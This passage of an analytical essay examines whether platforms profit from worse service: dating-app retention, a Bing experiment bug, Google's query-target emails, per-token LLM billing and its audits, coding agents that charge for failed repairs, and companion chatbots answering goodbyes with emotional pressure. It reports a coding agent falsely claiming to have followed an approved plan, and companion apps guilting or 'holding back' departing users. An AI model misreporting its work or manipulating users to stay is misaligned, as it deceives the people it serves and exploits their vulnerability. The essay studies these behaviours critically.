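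A class action filed in February 2024, *Oksayan v. Match Group*, comes closest to alleging deliberate delay. Clarkson Law Firm brought it for several former customers. According to Groundwork's summary, the complaint alleges that Match Group uses algorithms to hide good matches so it can sell upgrades, sends notifications that encourage compulsive checking, creates artificial scarcity with daily swipe limits, and uses a secret method to set different prices for different users. The plaintiffs say these practices lock users into a "pay-to-play loop".

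Anyone can see the swipe limits by using the app. Groundwork cites no internal documents or ruling to support the claim that Match Group hides good matches to make money. Match Group's general answer to this kind of criticism, which it gave to Planet Money, is that successful couples bring in business by recommending its apps.

Tinder's monthly users in the US fell from 18 million in early 2022 to 11 million in late 2025, which Groundwork treats as a sign of declining quality. If Groundwork is right about the cause, dissatisfied users do leave Tinder, but they may not leave its owner, Match Group. Match Group also owns Hinge, which has 18% of the market to Tinder's 25%. Because users who switch from Tinder to Hinge are still its customers, reputation puts less pressure on the company.

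### Users with few matches leave sooner

In *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026) looked at people who had logged in to a large Japanese dating platform in February 2025. They counted each person's matches that month and checked whether the person logged in again in March. Users with few matches were much more likely to have left, and the first few matches made more difference than later ones.

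In the revenue formula, this means that q, the chance of giving up, rises when the service gets worse, so a platform that withholds matches may well lose users before it can collect the extra fees. However, the published rates are relative to those of the users with the fewest matches, so we can't tell from them whether the actual effect is large enough to make delay unprofitable.

The data also can't show that the matches themselves kept people on the platform. Someone who rarely opens the app will get fewer matches and is less likely to log in next month anyway. And a login record doesn't distinguish a user who found a partner from one who gave up.

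A "match" on this platform is only a mutual like, which lets two people start a conversation. The study therefore supports the left side of Abeliuk and colleagues' curve, where giving people very little drives them away. It provides almost no evidence for or against the right side, where a very good match would also lead them to leave. A platform could keep its users supplied with likes and conversations that seldom turn into relationships, and these data would look much the same. So the study limits how much a platform can gain by giving users very few matches, but does little to limit how much it can gain from matches that seldom lead to relationships.

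Kishimoto and colleagues then designed an algorithm to maximise retention. For each possible recommendation, it estimates how much a match would raise both people's chances of staying. Suppose one more match would raise a popular user's chance of staying from 95% to 96%, and a newcomer's from 50% to 70%. The algorithm would prioritise the newcomer, even if the popular user is more likely to be liked back.

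In a simulation with artificial data, this approach kept more users than the alternatives while producing only about 70% as many matches as an algorithm designed to maximise matches. It also retained the most users in a simulation based on the Japanese platform's data. Two of the researchers work at CyberAgent, a Japanese internet company. The paper calls retention the ultimate goal of most platforms, especially those that rely on subscriptions.

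Thirty per cent fewer matches may not mean that users were harmed. The algorithm shifts matches from people who already have plenty to people who have almost none, which could help more users find someone. But it could also withhold a useful introduction from someone who would stay on the app anyway. The researchers measured logins rather than how many people found a partner, so they can't tell these effects apart.

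### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

The best-documented case of a company earning more from worse service was an accident, caused by a bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), who worked there, describe it in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*. The experiment randomly assigned some users to a changed version of Bing and compared them with users of the normal one. Because of the bug, users of the changed version saw very poor search results. They made over 10% more queries each, and revenue per user rose by over 30%.

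Users who didn't find what they wanted had to search again. They also clicked on more ads, because the ads now looked good compared with the results. The second effect was probably larger. If queries rose by 10% and revenue by 30%, revenue per query rose by about 18%.

Two of Bing's main goals were to increase its share of all search queries and its revenue per search, and Microsoft rewarded many projects for doing so. The bug raised both measures. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if these measures were right for judging experiments, Bing ought to degrade its results on purpose.

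To find a better measure, they split the number of distinct queries a month into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The number of users doesn't help judge an experiment, since the experimenters decide how many people see each version. Queries per session should usually fall as search improves, because people find the answer sooner. But it also falls when people give up, so Bing should reduce it only if users still complete their tasks. The remaining measure is sessions per user, which Kohavi and colleagues chose as the key number to increase because they reasoned that satisfied users come back with more questions.

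An invented example shows why it matters to separate queries per session from sessions per user. A thousand users who each have ten sessions a month and make two queries per session make 20,000 queries a month. If worse results raise queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22,000. If frustration then cuts each user's sessions to nine, the total falls to 19,800. A short experiment would detect the extra queries long before it detected the lost sessions.

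Kohavi and colleagues compare the bug to a price rise in a shop, which brings in more money until customers go elsewhere. They are confident that Bing's users would leave too, but they don't report how many Bing would have lost. With revenue per session up 30%, sessions per user would have to fall by about 23% before Bing was worse off. A fall that large seems plausible for a search engine whose users could easily switch to Google, but less so for one whose users have no better alternative.

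Their solution also suits search better than dating. People have new questions every day, so another session often means the last one went well. Someone who opens a dating app for the sixth month running probably hasn't found a partner. When people use an assistant both for daily questions and for a long job search, its statistics mix the two kinds of visit.

### Google's shortage of queries

Google's managers faced the same choice of measures, with more money at stake. Many of their emails are public on the Justice Department's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC [2020]* (2023) page of trial exhibits.

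In an October 2018 email about revenue targets, Prabhakar Raghavan (2018), who ran Google's advertising business, reported meeting many engineers and product managers who wanted to quit. They thought the company paid "lip service to the user experience" while squeezing out revenue. Raghavan was relaying their complaint, and he wrote that he was prepared to argue the point forcefully. But he also stated as a fact that showing ads on a wider range of searches, one way of increasing ad revenue, did users some harm.

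By the following February, growth in queries had slowed. More queries give Google more chances to show ads, so the advertising and finance teams wanted the search team to commit to increasing queries. Search managers discussed this in the thread that ends with Gomes (2019), *Getting ridiculous*. One of them, Shashi Thakur, compared search to a shopping mall in which each store is a task, each product a visitor looks at is a query, and each purchase is a click on an ad. His team wanted people to visit often but complete each task efficiently. That meant fewer queries per visit, so he wrote that the team could not fine-tune for queries "unless we abandon work on efficient journeys".

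His colleague Nick Fox thought the team could avoid this problem by looking for reasonable changes that increased queries and not counting efficiency improvements against the target. Thakur replied that it was the same product and the same user. Ben Gomes, the head of search, mostly sided with Thakur. He wrote that the team was "getting too close to the money" and that it should help investigate a loss of queries but not a loss of revenue.

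The day before, the advertising team had declared a "code yellow", Google's term for an internal emergency (Dischler, 2019, *Search revenue code yellow*). *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads*, a Bloomberg report from the trial published in The Star, describes how engineers from search and Chrome spent seven weeks trying to find out why queries had slowed. When the code yellow ended in mid-March, Raghavan praised their "heroic" work but warned that queries were still weak and that the annual plan would need "drastic steps".

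Gomes drafted an angry reply. He wrote that Google could easily increase queries for a while in "user negative ways", such as turning off spelling correction or ranking improvements, or filling the page with suggestions for refining the search. He showed the draft to other executives but never sent it to Raghavan. At the trial he testified that these were "things we would never do", and that he disliked queries as a metric because a better product helps people find answers quickly.

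The testimony is believable. The draft reads as an argument against the target, and someone planning to disable spelling correction would hardly present it as absurd. But the draft does show that Google's head of search understood that worse search would mean more queries, which Microsoft had found out by accident. Gomes and Raghavan then met and agreed to replace the query count with a metric based on groups of queries. If each group counts once, making someone search three times for the same thing no longer raises the metric. About a year later Gomes left the job, and Raghavan went on to run both search and advertising.

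### A proposal to bring back a worse address bar

Another email thread, from later that spring, is more troubling than Gomes's draft because people in it discussed a real option. Seven months earlier, Google had changed Chrome's address bar, which helped users but reduced the number of searches. The advertising team wanted those searches back, and one possibility was to undo the change.

Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, argued against the rollback. He wrote that everyone agreed it would be "worse for users and product usability", and offered other ways to increase queries that he considered good for users. Google had already removed the change for some people in an experiment, and some of them had reported the removal online as a bug. Fox accepted that the new version was better but doubted that it mattered much to people's overall experience of Chrome, and he pointed out that the sums were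 large.

Three days later, in *Important SQV Update*, Jerry Dischler (2019) warned that without more queries Google would miss its quarterly plan, the sales team would miss its quota and the share price would suffer. ("SQV" refers to the volume of search queries.) He asked the group whether it was "worth reconsidering a rollback", or whether quick changes could increase queries, such as making the search box more prominent on a new tab. He said he was proud of Google's "pure approach" and did not want people to think they were doing this because the advertising team needed revenue, but the revenue shortfall was the reason he gave.

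The thread ends without a decision, so it is evidence of a proposal and a motive, but not that Google carried the proposal out. Perhaps most telling, Sabharwal conceded that, knowing what they now knew, they would probably not have launched the address bar changes until they could balance them with others that increased queries. A target for queries could therefore have kept an improvement from users without anyone making the product worse. That kind of delay would be almost impossible to see from outside, because users would not notice the absence of a feature they had never seen.

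The Star reported that a Google spokesperson, responding to the trial evidence, said advertising doesn't affect the company's ordinary search results. The address bar emails don't contradict this, since they are about how Chrome leads people to search, not how Google ranks the results.

### What the court found about quality

In August 2024, the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising through exclusive distribution agreements, according to the summary in the court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The court did not rule against Google for degrading search. In the 2024 ruling, it called Google the industry's "highest quality search engine" and attributed much of its success to its engineers and business decisions.

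Even so, an internal Google study found that the company could make its search product worse without losing revenue, according to *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, a summary of the ruling by the law firm Jenner & Block. The court treated this finding as evidence of monopoly power. It also noted that Google changes its products without worrying that users might go elsewhere.

Market share affects how far to trust Kohavi and colleagues' argument that bad search drives customers away. Bing handles roughly 6% of US search queries, so its unhappy users have an obvious alternative. Google handled nearly 90% in 2020. A company that dominant can expect few users to leave when quality drops, which removes the main penalty for letting users' goals go unmet. But dominance doesn't prove that a company has degraded its product, since the company may still care about quality out of professional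 pride or fear of future rivals.

The court did find that Google had made one product worse, though the customers affected were advertisers. *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, a set of slides on the Justice Department's website, quotes the court's finding that advertisers now received less information about the searches that triggered their ads and could no longer opt out of keyword matching. The court also found that Google had profitably raised the price of these ads well above the competitive level.

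### Sorting the evidence

Only the address bar emails show people inside a company weighing a known harm to users against revenue. The Bing bug is stronger evidence that worse service increases revenue, because it comes from a randomised experiment on real users, but the bug was unintentional.

| Case | Incentive: could worse service pay? | Conduct: did a company provide it? | Intent: did anyone choose it for revenue? |
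|---|---|---|---|
| Planet-mining game | It raised return visits, with no rival service available | No company took part | The researchers built it to test the effect |
| Fraudulent accounts on Match.com | Yes, if they sold subscriptions | Alleged by the FTC, then settled | Alleged |
| Hidden matches on Match Group's apps | Plausible | Alleged in the 2024 lawsuit | Alleged |
| Japanese retention study | Limited, because users with few matches leave | The algorithm ran only in simulations | Retention was the stated aim, not failed matches |
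| Bing bug | Yes, in the short term | Yes, by accident | No |
| Gomes's draft | Yes, he expected more queries | No | No, he was arguing against it |
| Chrome's address bar | Yes, undoing the change raised queries | Only for users in an experiment | Proposed for revenue, with no decision recorded |
| 2024 Google ruling | Google could degrade search without losing revenue | Found for advertisers, not for people searching | Not shown for people searching |

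## Does charging by the token reward longer answers?

A company that sells a language model by the token earns more from a longer answer, whether or not the extra length helps the user. A search engine funded by advertising also earns more when people have to search again, but the company selling tokens profits more directly because it charges for the text itself. How far a provider can exploit per-token pricing depends on what users can check and what alternatives they have.

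### What a token bill contains

A provider usually sets one price for the text a user sends (input), a lower one for input it has recently processed and stored (cached input), and a higher one for the text the model writes (output). Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, calculate the expected charge for a request as

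C = (n_in − n_cached)·p_in + n_cached·p_cached + n_out·p_out

where each n is a number of tokens and each p a price per token. Output prices vary enormously. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists prices per million output tokens on 24 September 2026 that include $0.50 for Grok-4.1-Fast, $30 for GPT-5.5 and $60 for OpenAI's older o1.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Users often can't read these reasoning tokens, but they pay for them as output. Suppose a provider charges $30 per million output tokens, and its model writes 2,700 tokens of hidden reasoning followed by a 300-token answer. The output costs 9 cents, and less than one cent of that is for the answer.

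The price list is therefore a poor guide to what an answer will cost. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 the 30 problems from a 2026 mathematics contest, five times each. Half of the calls cost about 4 cents or less, but the most expensive cost 53 cents. In the same session, Moon also ran the problems with an explicit request for "high" effort. Those calls cost 8 cents on average instead of 7. They produced 139 correct answers out of 150 instead of 137, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's documentation gives high effort as the default, so the two requests should have been equivalent, and no buyer could have predicted the difference in cost from the listed price.

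A provider that charges by the token can overcharge by reporting more tokens than the model produced, making the model write longer answers, or using more test-time compute than the task merits. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to produce an answer, including hidden reasoning and discarded drafts.

Reporting a false count is the most profitable of the three per token, because the provider doesn't have to generate the extra tokens. A provider that collects $10 for tokens that cost it $8 makes a profit of $2. Generating 10% more tokens brings in another $1 and costs another 80 cents, so the profit rises to $2.20. If the provider only reports 10% more, the profit rises to $3. But a false count is the hardest to excuse, whereas a provider can say that a longer answer was more thorough.

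### Reporting more tokens than the model produced

The same text can be split into different numbers of tokens, because a model's vocabulary contains both whole words and fragments of words. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers a question with "Damascus", generated as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much, while the user would see the same word. This is a case of moral hazard, since only the provider observes how the model generated the text.

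Requiring providers to disclose the probabilities the model gave to each possible next token would help, because some ways of dividing a word are too unlikely to be believable. But Velasco and colleagues found that a dishonest provider could still overcharge profitably under that rule. They propose charging by the character instead. "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider divides it, so lying about the tokens would not raise the price. They prove that, among pricing schemes that add up a price for each token, only those that charge in proportion to the number of characters remove the incentive to misreport.

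Charging by the character instead of the token doesn't have to reduce a provider's income. If its tokens average four characters, it could charge a quarter of the old token price for each character and collect about the same amount overall. Its profit would vary from token to token, because a long token would sell for more than a short one but cost about the same to generate.

Charging by the character still rewards longer answers, though, since an answer with twice as many characters costs twice as much. It is also less useful for hidden reasoning, because users can't count characters in text they never see.

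An alternative is to keep token pricing and check the counts. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a test for a trusted outside auditor with access to the model's token probabilities. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that exact text, and subtracts this from the number the provider reported to get the difference, E. The auditor keeps a running score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λE after each answer, where λ is a small number that sets how strongly the score reacts to E.

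If the provider is honest, the differences average out to zero and the score has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the provider adds tokens, the score tends to grow. For example, if λ is 0.05 and every report is exactly two tokens too long, the score grows by 10% with each answer and passes 20 after 32 answers. In experiments with several open models, the test detected dishonest reporting within about 70 answers. A customer of a closed model can't run the test unless the provider shares the necessary probabilities, either voluntarily or under a legal duty.

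Lin and colleagues bought access to GPT-4o through ten gateways, companies that resell many providers' models through a single account, and compared each charge with the gateway's published prices and reported token counts. Eight gateways charged the expected amount. The other two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%. The researchers couldn't see inside the billing systems, so the overcharges could be either mistakes or fraud. The findings also cover only resellers, not the companies that make the models.

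A bill can be accurate and still be inflated. One of the eight correct bills came from a gateway that returned 82% more output tokens than OpenAI's own service did on the same prompts, and charged its listed price for them. The gateway may have used a different model from the one it advertised, which Lin and colleagues suspect of several gateways.

### Longer answers with an accurate count

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, looked for services that secretly make a model write more. Their definition covers any undisclosed intervention that increases billable output, even if the provider says it was trying to improve the answers.

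Answer length alone can't show whether a provider has pushed its model towards longer answers, because nobody outside the company knows how long the answers would otherwise have been. The audit therefore sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with added text that encourages a longer answer. This encouragement normally makes the answer much longer, but it has less effect if the provider has already pushed the model towards long answers, so a small increase is a warning sign.

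Chen and colleagues first tested the audit on four open models, where they knew which services they had manipulated. With 20 questions per audit, it detected 85.1% of the manipulation on average, across services that lengthened from none to all of their answers. It raised false alarms in 0.02% of audits when the model had no standing instructions, and in 1.83% when the model was instructed to be a helpful assistant. The highest false alarm rate for any one model was 7.3%, with that instruction.

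Chen and colleagues then audited 15 anonymous services that offered GPT models and flagged seven. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, they would expect fewer than one false alarm. But the researchers did not know how the services were set up, so they warn that the results are not conclusive evidence that any provider deliberately lengthened its answers.

The detailed results give further reason for caution. All seven flagged services advertised a version of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6, while none of the four that advertised the older GPT-4o-mini were flagged. Perhaps the newer models respond less to encouragement. The error rates come from Llama, Ministral and Qwen models, and may not hold for GPT. But services that advertised the same model sometimes got different results, which the model alone can't easily explain. Six of the seven scored exactly at the threshold for an alarm, so a slightly stricter rule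 would have flagged only one. Running the audit on OpenAI's own service for the same models would help show whether the alarms come from the models or the services.

Existing audits also have a general weakness, which is that some of them rely on evidence that the provider controls and could manipulate.

### More computation than the task is worth

A provider can also count every token correctly, improve the answer, and still leave its customers worse off. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows how with an example of two competing providers. Each can run its model with low or high test-time compute and charges 25% above cost. A user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02.

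| Provider 1, per query | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| What that accuracy is worth to the user | $1.40 | $1.80 |
| Cost to the provider | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Price | $0.3125 | $1.25 |
| User's gain (worth minus price) | $1.0875 | $0.55 |
| Provider's profit (price minus cost) | $0.0625 | $0.25 |
| Total welfare (worth minus cost) | $1.15 | $0.80 |

Moving to high compute adds 20 points of accuracy, worth $0.40 to the user, but costs an extra $0.75 to produce. Total welfare falls by the difference, $0.35. But the provider's profit is a fixed percentage of its costs, so quadrupling the cost quadruples the profit.

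No competitor offers the cheaper kind of answer at a similar quality, which would leave the user better off. Provider 2's low-compute answers are 50% accurate and cost $0.625, leaving the user a gain of $0.375. Its high-compute answers are 95% accurate but cost $12.50, far more than they are worth. The user therefore stays with Provider 1, for a gain of $0.55.

This example follows a general rule. Velasco and colleagues analyse the market's Nash equilibrium, a state in which no provider can earn more by changing only its own level of compute. They prove that an equilibrium always exists, and that providers will reach one if they keep adjusting their compute one at a time to raise their profits. If users always choose the best value, the provider able to offer the best deal serves everyone. It uses as much compute as it can while still giving users more value than any rival could offer.

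So the rival's best offer limits how much computation a provider can waste. In the example, Provider 1 could spend another 13 cents per query on computation that added no accuracy, raise its price to match, and still leave the user a gain of slightly more than $0.375. If a rival offered a gain of $0.60, Provider 1 would have to return to low compute or lose the customer.

To estimate the size of the problem, Velasco and colleagues simulated markets using measured accuracies and token counts from real models. In one simulation, nine providers with small Llama and Qwen models competed to answer school mathematics problems. Each could generate up to 64 answers to a question and submit the one that a separate model scored highest. The best achievable welfare was 1.19 times the welfare at equilibrium. The paper therefore calls the market up to 19% inefficient, which corresponds to losing 16% of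 the possible welfare. With three providers running reasoning models, the inefficiency was only about 0.6%.

The second number matters as much as the first, because reasoning models are the ones that produce large hidden bills. Both numbers depend on assumed values for accuracy and an assumed 25% margin, and the models tested were small. The simulation also assumes that users accurately know average quality and price, which real users seldom do. Users who can't tell a 70% accurate service from a 90% accurate one can't punish a provider for wasting their money, so actual waste could be greater than the simulation predicts.

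### An auction instead of a meter

Velasco and colleagues propose replacing the token meter with a reverse second-price auction, so called because sellers do the bidding and the payment depends on the second-best offer. A user gives an independent platform some sample questions. Each provider bids a quality, expressed as what its answers are worth to the user, and a price. The platform gives the job to the provider with the largest difference between the two. The user then pays

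payment = winner's quality − value offered by the runner-up

The winner's own price isn't part of this formula and affects only who wins, so a provider does best by bidding its true cost. Extra compute raises the payment by exactly what the added quality is worth to the user. A provider therefore gains from using more compute only when the improvement is worth more to the user than the compute costs.

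In the auction, Provider 1 from the example above bids its low-compute service, worth $1.40, at its cost of $0.25, so its offer is $1.40 − $0.25 = $1.15. Provider 2's best offer is $1.00 − $0.50 = $0.50. Provider 1 wins and receives $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90, for a profit of $0.65. With high compute it would receive $1.30 but keep only $0.30 after costs, so it chooses low compute and total welfare returns to $1.15.

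But the user ends up with $0.50, less than the $0.55 from the wasteful service. With only one weak rival, the winner keeps nearly all of the benefit. The auction guarantees the highest total welfare, but how much of it users get depends on competition.

Users did better in the simulations. In the market with nine providers, the winner generated two answers per question instead of the 16 that were typical under token pricing. The price fell from about $0.0012 to $0.0003 per query, and users' gain rose by 29%. With reasoning models, users gained 2.8% and the provider's profit tripled.

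The auction works only if someone measures the quality of the answers. Velasco and colleagues suggest that the platform could test a sample of the winner's answers and base the payment on the result, which would make the auction similar to a contract that pays for results. Automatic tests can check whether code runs, but they are much less useful for judging advice on a divorce. Providers could also collude on their bids, and those that earned less under the auction would have little reason to join unless it brought them more customers.

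### Coding agents that charge for failed repairs

Coding agents are an example of how token billing affects a user whose goal stays unmet. An agent reads files, edits them and runs tests, often over dozens of steps. At each step it resends the accumulated history to the model, so most of its tokens are repeated input. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that, at low effort, output made up just 3.6% of an agent's tokens but 53.6% of its cost at the prices of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

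In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. Token use varied by up to 30 times between runs on the same problem. When the researchers ranked each problem's four runs by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

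Failed attempts generally cost more than successful ones. The models used more tokens on the 100 problems that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports a similar gap on a single software task, where failed runs used a median of 181,806 input tokens and completed runs used 81,510. If half of all attempts fail, a user pays for an average of one failed run per completed run, or roughly 263,000 input tokens instead of 82,000.

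None of this shows that anyone made the agents fail. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), which also found that failing attempts produce more output, warns that a difficult situation could cause both the failure and the extra effort. Bai and colleagues think the models probably lack a reliable way to recognise that a problem is beyond them. A provider that charges by the token has little financial reason to build one, though not building it would be neglect rather than sabotage. The gap also varied greatly by model, with Kimi-K2 using about two million more tokens on the failed problems than on the solved ones and GPT-5 using less than half a million more. OpenAI sells GPT-5 by the token too, so charging this way doesn't force a company to build a wasteful model.

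Companies that sell coding agents often charge in credits, which users spend as the agent works. Replit, whose agent builds apps from written instructions, can charge for a request in its Power and Max modes "even when no code changes". That can be fair, since explaining a program also takes computation, but it is harder to defend when the user asked for a repair. In a post on Replit's forum, *Agent 4 fixes have chewed up all my credits TO DO NOTHING!*, a customer complains that they asked for the same simple change three times and ran out of credits, then found that the agent had never added the earlier work to the code.

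Users of Cursor, a rival coding tool, have made similar complaints. In the thread *Charging for Agent Hallucinations*, one user accepts paying for honest mistakes but objects to paying for the cleanup after an agent ignores an approved plan and then falsely reports following it. Another participant replies that the terms of service don't support a refund. These threads show that users pay for failed repairs, but not how often repairs fail, because angry customers are more likely to post than satisfied ones.

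Replit also gives advice that would reduce its own revenue. In its billing FAQ, it recommends a setting that makes the agent review its own work and avoid "costly rework". A company trying to profit from failed repairs would probably not recommend this, though Replit could protect its customers fully by not charging for the rework.

### How far price competition restrains providers

Competition has cut the price of a token. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), reasoning models once cost 83 times as much per token as ordinary ones. Within two quarters they cost about half as much as ordinary ones, mainly because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap reasoning model that anyone could download and run.

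Yet a bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and providers compete mostly on the listed price. A model that charges $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 costs 2 cents per answer. One that charges $5 and uses 6,000 costs 3 cents, though its listed price is half as high. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026), a study Moon cites, found that the model with the lower listed price was the more expensive one in about a third of 336 comparisons. On the problems in Bai and colleagues' study, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5.

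Buyers who measure the cost of a finished task can avoid this problem. A company that sends a provider millions of requests can run the same tasks on several models and switch to the cheapest, which gives providers a strong reason to keep token counts down. An individual with one broken program can't make that comparison, and even after the work is done doesn't know what a rival would have charged. Asking the agent for an estimate doesn't help much either, since Bai and colleagues found that models predict their own token use poorly and underestimate it.

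Individuals do notice when their allowance runs out. TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026), a review of online discussions among subscribers to coding tools, found that talk of cancelling was most prominent where use of expensive models is charged against a monthly allowance at per-token rates. Such talk is weaker evidence than actual cancellations, but if those users do leave, a provider that inflates its bills will lose some of the gain.

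### Why a flat fee reverses the incentive

Under a flat subscription, every extra token costs the deployer money. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and each answer costs the deployer 2 cents, someone who asks 100 questions leaves $18 for other expenses and profit, while someone who asks 1,000 leaves nothing. The deployer therefore gains from short answers, cheaper models and strict usage limits.

Switching from token billing to a flat fee tends to give users too little computation instead of too much. On a flat fee, Provider 1 would choose the lower of its two levels of compute, because that saves $0.75 per query and brings in the same revenue. This is the right choice for the user in the example, who values a point of accuracy at $0.02. But a user who values a point at $0.05, perhaps because a mistake in a contract would be expensive, would get $1.00 worth of extra accuracy for that $0.75.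 Provider 1 would still choose low compute, unless it expected poor answers to make the user cancel.

Under the flat fee, a failed attempt costs the user nothing extra, and the deployer pays for it. In a post titled *Cursor makes us pay for failed tasks, it is not justifiable*, a programmer reports that most of the agent's attempts fail, and adds that this was tolerable as long as usage wasn't "billed per token". Paying for failures gives the deployer a reason to prevent them, which it could do by improving the agent or by limiting how often people can try.

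Subscribers are most likely to notice this in their usage limits. In November 2026, OpenAI told users of Codex, its coding agent, that it had been undercounting the usage from some requests. According to *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* (Gupta, 2026), users now reach their limits sooner for the same price, and the company gave no figures. OpenAI may simply have corrected an error that had favoured its customers, as it said, but without figures, subscribers can't tell whether it did that or reduced their allowance.

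Many plans now combine the two ways of charging, so the deployer's incentive can reverse mid-month. Replit's Core plan includes $20 of credits. Until the credits run out, further work by the agent costs Replit money and brings in no new revenue. After that, Replit bills separately for agent use, so each repair attempt adds to the customer's bill.

When a deployer charges users a flat fee but pays its model provider by the token, the provider earns more from long answers at the deployer's expense. The deployer then has good reason to check the provider's token counts on the user's behalf, but no similar reason to make sure the answers are long enough.

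## Do companion and mental-health chatbots hold on to users who want to leave?

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant, and someone who opens one may just want company. A long conversation can then be the goal, whereas someone who asks a coding agent for a repair wants the conversation to end in working code. Heavy use of a companion app therefore doesn't show that the app is keeping anyone from what they came for.

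Companion chatbots seem to relieve loneliness, at least briefly. In the experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people talked to a chatbot every day for a week and felt less lonely after each session than before it. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, so the longer decline is poor evidence that the chatbot helped. About half of the users of Replika, a popular companion app, have romantic relationships with their companions, according to research reported in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). Many of them probably have no goal that would lead them to cancel once they reached it.

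### Who gains from a longer session

In Shirali's model, a user's deliberate side decides whether to start a session, and their impulsive side decides how long it lasts. An algorithm designed to increase engagement chooses what to offer. One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot with an affirming mode, which keeps people talking by validating their feelings. In the model, everyone talks for longer in this mode, but only some users get more out of it. Others would make better progress in a mode that challenged them. The algorithm therefore can't use session length to determine which group a user belongs to.

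A user who wants the challenging mode can steer the algorithm by refusing affirming sessions, but that means going without comfort in the meantime. Suppose an affirming session is worth 8 to this user and a challenging one is worth 10. Refusing once costs 8 and gains 2 in each later session, so it takes four later sessions to recover the loss. In general, refusing pays only if the user plans over more than

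r_b / (r_b − r_a)

sessions, where r_b is the value of the better session and r_a the value of the tempting one. With these invented numbers the threshold is 10/2 = 5. A user who looks less far ahead accepts the affirming mode every time, and the algorithm keeps offering it. This result applies when enough other users prefer the affirming mode to make it the default. A person in distress seems unlikely to plan five sessions ahead in order to train a piece of software.

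Shirali's remedy is to let users signal that they aren't interested, for example by pressing a button that takes a little effort. If pressing it takes 1 unit of effort, and affirming sessions last twice as long as challenging ones, the threshold falls from 5 sessions to 3.5.

A goodbye signals that the user has decided to stop, so researchers can study how an app responds to it without first settling how long a good conversation should be.

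### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Farewells appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellness app. They were more common in longer conversations and appeared in over half of the longest ones, so an app gets the most chances to respond to a goodbye from its most engaged users.

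The researchers then tested six of the most-downloaded companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye used emotional pressure.

The share of replies that did so was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The average was 37.4% across these five apps, or 31% including Flourish, which produced no such replies.

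About a third of these replies applied mild pressure, suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, as a human friend might. But the companions on the five apps answered roughly one goodbye in twenty by describing themselves physically holding the user back or by refusing permission to go.

The apps' sources of revenue explain the differences only loosely. Flourish, which had no advertisements or paid extras, fits the theory that revenue drives the behavior, but it is only one app, and its purpose and legal form also differ from the others'. Chai had both advertisements and paid extras, yet it had the lowest rate among the other five. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a possessive character may try to keep the user from leaving because its creator wrote it that way. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from developers'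 instructions, from training, or arise without deliberate design, and whether the apps' designers know how common they are.

### Which replies work, and which drive people away

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of these replies by asking 1,161 US adults to chat with a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random, five of them taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one such reply from an imaginary app and rated how much they would want to stop using the app.

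| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Wish to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Remark that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea not to abandon the companion | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

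All five replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. The Harvard Gazette reported an increase of up to 14 times, but that ratio is high mainly because hardly anyone wrote back after a neutral farewell. The most effective reply added about three messages and 80 seconds.

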